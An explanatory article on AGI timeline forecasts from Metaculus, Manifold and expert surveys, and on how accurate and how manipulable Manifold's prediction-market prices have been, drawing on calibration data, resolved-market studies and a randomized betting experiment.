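Metaculus runs two popular questions on AGI and publishes a median forecast for each. One is about "weakly general" AI, which has to do things that a typical college graduate finds easy. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, these include solving the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A single system has to do all of these tasks and be able to explain itself. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which stood at 29% in March 2025, a trader bet Ṁ500 on NO because of the video game and the single-system rule.

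The criteria for Metaculus's "general" AI are much harder to meet, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies them in full. One system has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer 90% of the questions in a broad knowledge test and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. But nobody has to run these tests, because a credible statement by the developers is enough, or a majority vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts. Metaculus forecasters therefore have less reason than traders in "AGI When?" to add years to their forecasts in case a test never takes place.

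| Question | What has to happen | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI, Metaculus | One system handles tasks easy for a graduate, including a video game | Median September 2027 | mid-2026 |
| "General" AI, Metaculus | Two-hour Turing test, model car, knowledge and programming tests | Median November 2030 | mid-2026 |
| "AGI When?", Manifold | An AI could fool expert judges in a long interview | Average 2036 or 2038 | March 2026 |
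| Hendrycks definition, Manifold | Score above 95% on ten mental abilities, open to customers | 44% before 2030, 60% before 2032 | December 2025 |
| RemNi's series, Manifold | Announced AI with broad, human-like ability to learn | 29% before 2029 | April 2026 |

The copied market on Manifold shows how much of the gap can come from averaging. It had an expected year of 2036 with 23 traders, apparently in spring 2025. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), with identical criteria, had a median of April 2030 in February 2025. The two crowds may have disagreed, but the gap could also exist without disagreement, because one figure is an average and the other is a median. Metaculus forecasters put a quarter of their probability after April 2038, and 1.7% after 2199. That 1.7% alone would add about three years to an average, compared with placing it at the median.

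The Metaculus date has also moved back and forth. On the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the median for general AI had slipped to June 2033 by October 2025 and was back in 2030 by mid-2026. This fits Wiblin's account in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July. He recalled widespread pessimism about AI progress in October 2025 and then a sharp reversal in December, when programmers found that new AI agents could finish substantial projects alone. Three months after that reversal, "AGI When?" still had an expected year of 2036 or 2038, later than in May 2025. Worries about the test might explain why its expected year didn't become earlier, though the copies are too few to be sure.

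Surveys have produced far later dates. The forum discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance that AI would automate all human jobs by 2116. In a 2022 survey, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2081. Both surveys came before most of the progress that Wiblin describes. The expert question is also much more demanding than any of the markets, since an AI could fool every judge in a Turing test without being able to do physical jobs such as plumbing.

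### If AGI would be fatal

Fear of extinction can also lower the market probability of early AGI. One trader in the 2027 market argued that NO was the only reasonable bet, because if AGI existed, "we're all done for anyways, so no point having mana". Another replied that AGI would come and that the first trader would be alive and well for quite some time afterwards.

Say a trader puts the chance of AGI before the deadline at a, and the chance that it would kill them before they could collect at d. If they care about mana only while alive, a YES share at price q has an expected gain of

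a(1 − d)(1 − q) − (1 − a)q

which is zero when q = a(1 − d)/(1 − ad). A trader who thinks AGI is 50% likely, and 50% likely to be fatal that quickly, would pay only Ṁ0.33 for a YES share they meant to hold to the end. For most traders the effect is probably much smaller. In mid-2026 Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI, and with d at 1% the same trader would pay almost Ṁ0.50.

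The same fear makes 2049 more attractive than any earlier year in "AGI When?", because 2049 can pay out even if AGI never arrives. Suppose traders put 80% on 2030 and 20% on 2049 or later, for an average of about 2034. If they all thought AGI had a 50% chance of killing them before they could collect, the price of 2049 would rise to 33% and the average would move to about 2036. But anyone who buys 2049 in 2026 may wait more than two decades to be paid, so they have a reason to offer less for it.

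## How accurate Manifold's prices have been

Many thousands of Manifold markets have resolved, so anyone can compare their earlier prices with what happened. A description of the site on Manifold's *Which one is the most accurate prediction market? (2024)* puts its forecasts "on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability". Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, but Manifold can check calibration, meaning whether events priced at 30% happen about 30% of the time.

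Suppose traders price five markets at 80%, and four of them resolve YES. They price five more at 20%, and one resolves YES. These prices are perfectly calibrated. Pricing all ten markets at 50% would also have been perfectly calibrated, since five of the ten resolved YES, but nobody could have used those prices to tell which markets were more likely to resolve YES.

The Brier score separates the two cases. It is the average squared difference between the price and the outcome, counting YES as 1 and NO as 0, so lower is better. In the example, the price is off by 0.2 in eight markets and by 0.8 in two, which gives (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16. Leaving every market at 50% gives 0.25.

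The Brier skill score compares this with the result of forecasting the base rate, the share of markets that resolve YES, every time. If the base rate is b, that forecast scores b(1 − b), so

skill = 1 − Brier / (b(1 − b))

In the example, b is 0.5 and the skill is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always forecasting the base rate, and a negative skill is worse.

The 4-point claim concerns only calibration, so even uninformative prices could satisfy it. According to Manifold's *Calibration* page, a program samples 2% of past trades every hour from resolved yes-or-no questions with at least 15 traders. It averages the price before and after each trade, groups trades with similar prices, and checks how often each group's markets resolved YES. Markets with more trades therefore count more. Manifold notes that this method may understate its accuracy because traders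 usually correct a badly mistaken bet at once.

In January 2026 that page gave a Brier score of 0.174. Manifold has called any score between 0.1 and 0.2 "very good", but how good a score is depends on the questions.

### A study of resolved markets

In August 2026 a LessWrong user, Expertium, published *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* Expertium had Claude Opus 5, an AI model, download every resolved yes-or-no market except those that resolved N/A. Expertium then excluded markets that lasted less than seven days or had fewer than three traders, about a third of the total, and compared outcomes with prices three days after a market opened, halfway through its life, and three days before it resolved.

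Manifold's prices were too high by an average of about 8 percentage points early on, 6 at the midpoint and 1 near the end. Expertium didn't know why. Part of the reason may be that Manifold markets usually start at 50%, while only about 36% resolve YES. If nobody traded, the average price would be 14 points too high.

New Year's resolutions probably added to the gap. The study included 6,082 markets on resolutions for 2024, of which only 16.3% resolved YES. Forecasting 16.3% for every market would have given a Brier score of 0.136. The early prices did worse, with a skill of −0.277, which works out to a Brier score of about 0.174, the same as on Manifold's calibration page.

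The AI markets did better than that:

| Topic | Markets | Resolved YES | Skill, early | Skill, midpoint | Skill, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics (for comparison) | 6,146 | 36% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 34% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 37% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |

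On technical AI timelines, the squared error of the early prices was about 16% smaller than the error from forecasting 37% on every question. This comparison favors the constant forecast, because 37% is the share of those markets that resolved YES, which nobody knew when they opened.

Three days after opening, markets that took a year to resolve had prices that carried essentially no information beyond the base rate. Three days before the end, long-lived markets had more skill than short ones, and Expertium wondered why the early and late scores diverged. The timing of the snapshots explains at least some of the divergence. In a seven-day market, the early and late snapshots are one day apart, so their scores can hardly differ. In a year-long market, they are almost a year apart, and most of the relevant news arrives in between. Dillard's extinction market could still be in the first half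 of its life thirty years from now.

Predictions improved as trading volume rose from Ṁ100 to Ṁ10,000, with most of the gain in the first Ṁ1,000. Above Ṁ10,000, they stopped improving or got worse. A commenter suggested that "fun" markets might attract more trades and also be harder to predict. Whatever the cause, the Ṁ4.2 million of trading on Dillard's market is no evidence that its price is more reliable than that of a market with Ṁ10,000 of trading.

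Another commenter found a serious flaw in the method. The filters relied on each market's final duration and number of traders, which nobody could have known at the time of the early prices. For example, if a market is about whether a company will release a new model this year and the release comes on day four, the market resolves YES and the seven-day filter removes it. If there is no release, the market runs all year, resolves NO and stays in the sample. The filter therefore removes some of the quickest YES results, which makes the remaining prices look too high. Sorting markets by how long they lasted causes a similar problem.

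Expertium accepted the objection and tried to filter by each market's planned closing date instead, but found that Manifold overwrites that date when a market resolves early. Expertium then said the post would return to draft, because it was hard to remove the bias and still compare the same markets at all three moments. The post's numbers are therefore only a rough guide.

Other evidence on the bias toward YES is mixed. A defender of the site, who comments on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name "Manifold user", found the bias in Manifold's full history but not in markets since July 2023, based on prices at the midpoint. The lack of bias in newer markets is hard to reconcile with Expertium's 6-point gap, though Expertium's sample also included the older markets.

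Real-money markets also have biases. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices in political markets on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%, and that calibration varies with the topic, the time left and the size of the trades. If Manifold's errors vary in the same way, taking 8 points off the price of every new market would make some of them less accurate.

### Manifold against other forecasters

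It isn't fair to compare Manifold's site-wide Brier score of 0.168 with the 0.111 that Metaculus reported for itself, as one critic of Manifold did, because the two sites ask different questions. Always forecasting the base rate scores 0.0475 if 5% of a site's questions resolve YES, but 0.25 if half of them do. One Manifold user pointed out that Manifold also has far more questions that hardly anyone trades on, while Metaculus curates its list.

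A Metaculus employee made a fairer comparison with 64 questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold, averaging each site's error over the time both versions were open. The mean Brier score was 0.107 for Manifold and 0.084 for Metaculus, which did better on 48 of the 64. If the questions were independent, chance alone would almost never produce such a gap. But many of them were about the war in Ukraine, so a single surprise could affect several. The bot's operator chose the questions by personal preference, and Metaculus had many more forecasters on them. A Manifold user objected that the comparison came early in Manifold's life and shouldn't be applied to the site today.

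A yearly contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which participants give probabilities for events in the coming year, produced opposite results in two consecutive years. In 2022, according to *Who Predicted 2022* (2023), prediction markets beat 506 of the 508 participants on 61 questions. Most of the prices came from Manifold markets with fewer than ten traders. However, participants could spend only five minutes on each question, while traders could take as long as they liked.

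The 2023 contest had 50 questions and about 3,300 participants under the five-minute rule. *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports that Manifold did better than 89% of participants, a plain average of everyone's answers did better than 95%, and Metaculus did better than 99.5%. Manifold, with about 150 traders per market, did worse than the median answer of 150 randomly chosen participants. Scott Alexander, who runs the blog, wrote that the market mechanism "seems to be subtracting value" and suggested that somebody double-check.

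Manifold's defenders attribute this to the site's small size at the start of 2023. One Manifold user added that most of its later top traders either hadn't joined yet or didn't have enough mana to move prices. But the site's traders didn't expect Manifold to beat Metaculus in the 2024 contest either. An undated Manifold page shows the market "Will Manifold outperform Metaculus in the 2024 ACX Contest?" at 18%, with 17 traders.

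Manifold advertises its forecasts of the 2022 US midterm elections, which were more accurate than those of the real-money markets. *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?* ranks Manifold third, behind Metaculus and the polling site FiveThirtyEight, and estimates that similar results would have to recur 10 to 50 times before the differences between forecasters became statistically significant.

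A larger comparison, wasabipesto's *Calibration City*, matched 931 markets on Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. Kalshi led by a few percent, but no site was best on every topic, and Metaculus was best on science. Manifold's co-founder Austin Chen wrote that he was "slightly peeved" at how low his site ranked.

### How long a random bet lasts

Even if Manifold's prices are accurate on average, individual prices could still be open to manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly chose whether to bet each market's price up 5 points, bet it down 5 points or leave it alone. The bets created a 10-point gap between the raised and lowered groups, which should have closed if traders corrected every random price change.

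The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. In markets that hadn't resolved by then, 59% of the original effect remained.

One explanation is that traders treat the price itself as evidence. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a trader who starts with a belief π and sees a price p moves to a new belief of

λp + (1 − λ)π

where λ measures how much they learn from the price. Suppose a trader believed 10% and a random bet has pushed the price to 15%. With λ at 0.5, the trader now believes 12.5% and has no reason to push the price all the way back. With λ at 1, they believe 15% and don't bet at all.

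The model predicts faster correction in markets that have more traders or an outside forecast for traders to consult. The results weakly support both predictions. Markets with at least the median number of traders reversed 33% of the change within a week, compared with 17% for the rest (p = 0.056). Markets with a copy on Metaculus reversed 47%, compared with 23% for those without (p = 0.096).

Rasooly and Rozzi later found the effect in Manifold's sweepcash markets too, where traders could win dollars. They raised or lowered prices by 4 points in 110 of these markets. Traders again undid part of the change, but prices in the raised group stayed higher on average than those in the lowered group.

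Manifold argues on its calibration page that markets are protected from manipulation because traders can profit by correcting a wrong price. That protection is weakest in long-running markets. Rasooly and Rozzi thought such markets might be easier to manipulate, but their main experiment left out those due to resolve after 2025. Dillard's extinction market should be harder to shift than most because it has many traders, but a critic of the site claims that a few very rich users have held some extinction markets at the level they want, even though they expect to lose mana by doing so.

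### When traders already know the answer

On May 20, 2023, a user opened the market "Will there be another well-recognized letter/statement on AI risk by May 31, 2023?" Traders bid the probability down from 50% to 10%. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

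Some YES buyers had seen the statement in advance. A user called Hyperion knew the text, the signatories and the release date, and told two others on May 23. All three bought heavily. A few insiders also agreed not to buy above 55%, so they could keep buying cheaply without attracting attention.

Outsiders could still get a clue from the price, but it was hard to interpret. The site's top trader at the time, jack, was 95% sure that somebody had inside information but put the chance of a statement by the end of May at only 55%. The price was higher than that, so he bet NO and lost mana. Katja Grace, an AI researcher who had signed the statement, waited until it was public and then bought YES, moving the price from 59% to 92%, 24 minutes before the Center announced it on Twitter.

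Something similar could happen in an AGI market if employees of an AI company bet on a model the public hasn't seen, but nobody has inside information about whether humanity will survive to 2100.

### Questions that the record can't cover

Extinction markets can be scored only if people survive, so every scored one will have resolved NO. Even if traders price extinction at 14% and the true risk is 14%, the survivors may conclude that the price was 14 points too high, and a forecast of 0% will have a perfect Brier score. Yudkowsky's market won't be counted at all in studies that leave out N/A resolutions, as Expertium's did.

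AGI markets can resolve YES, but few have resolved so far. The 962 markets on technical AI timelines in Expertium's study had all resolved by August 2026, so they are weak evidence about questions that run to 2035 or 2048. Ryan Kidd, who gave $2,000 to wasabipesto's project, was also concerned that the AI questions he cared about most might not behave like the short ones that have already closed.

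The arrival of AGI wouldn't settle whether Manifold's traders can predict it, either. If an AI that fits RemNi's description appears in 2031, all of RemNi's markets with later deadlines should resolve YES together, but they would count as only one test.
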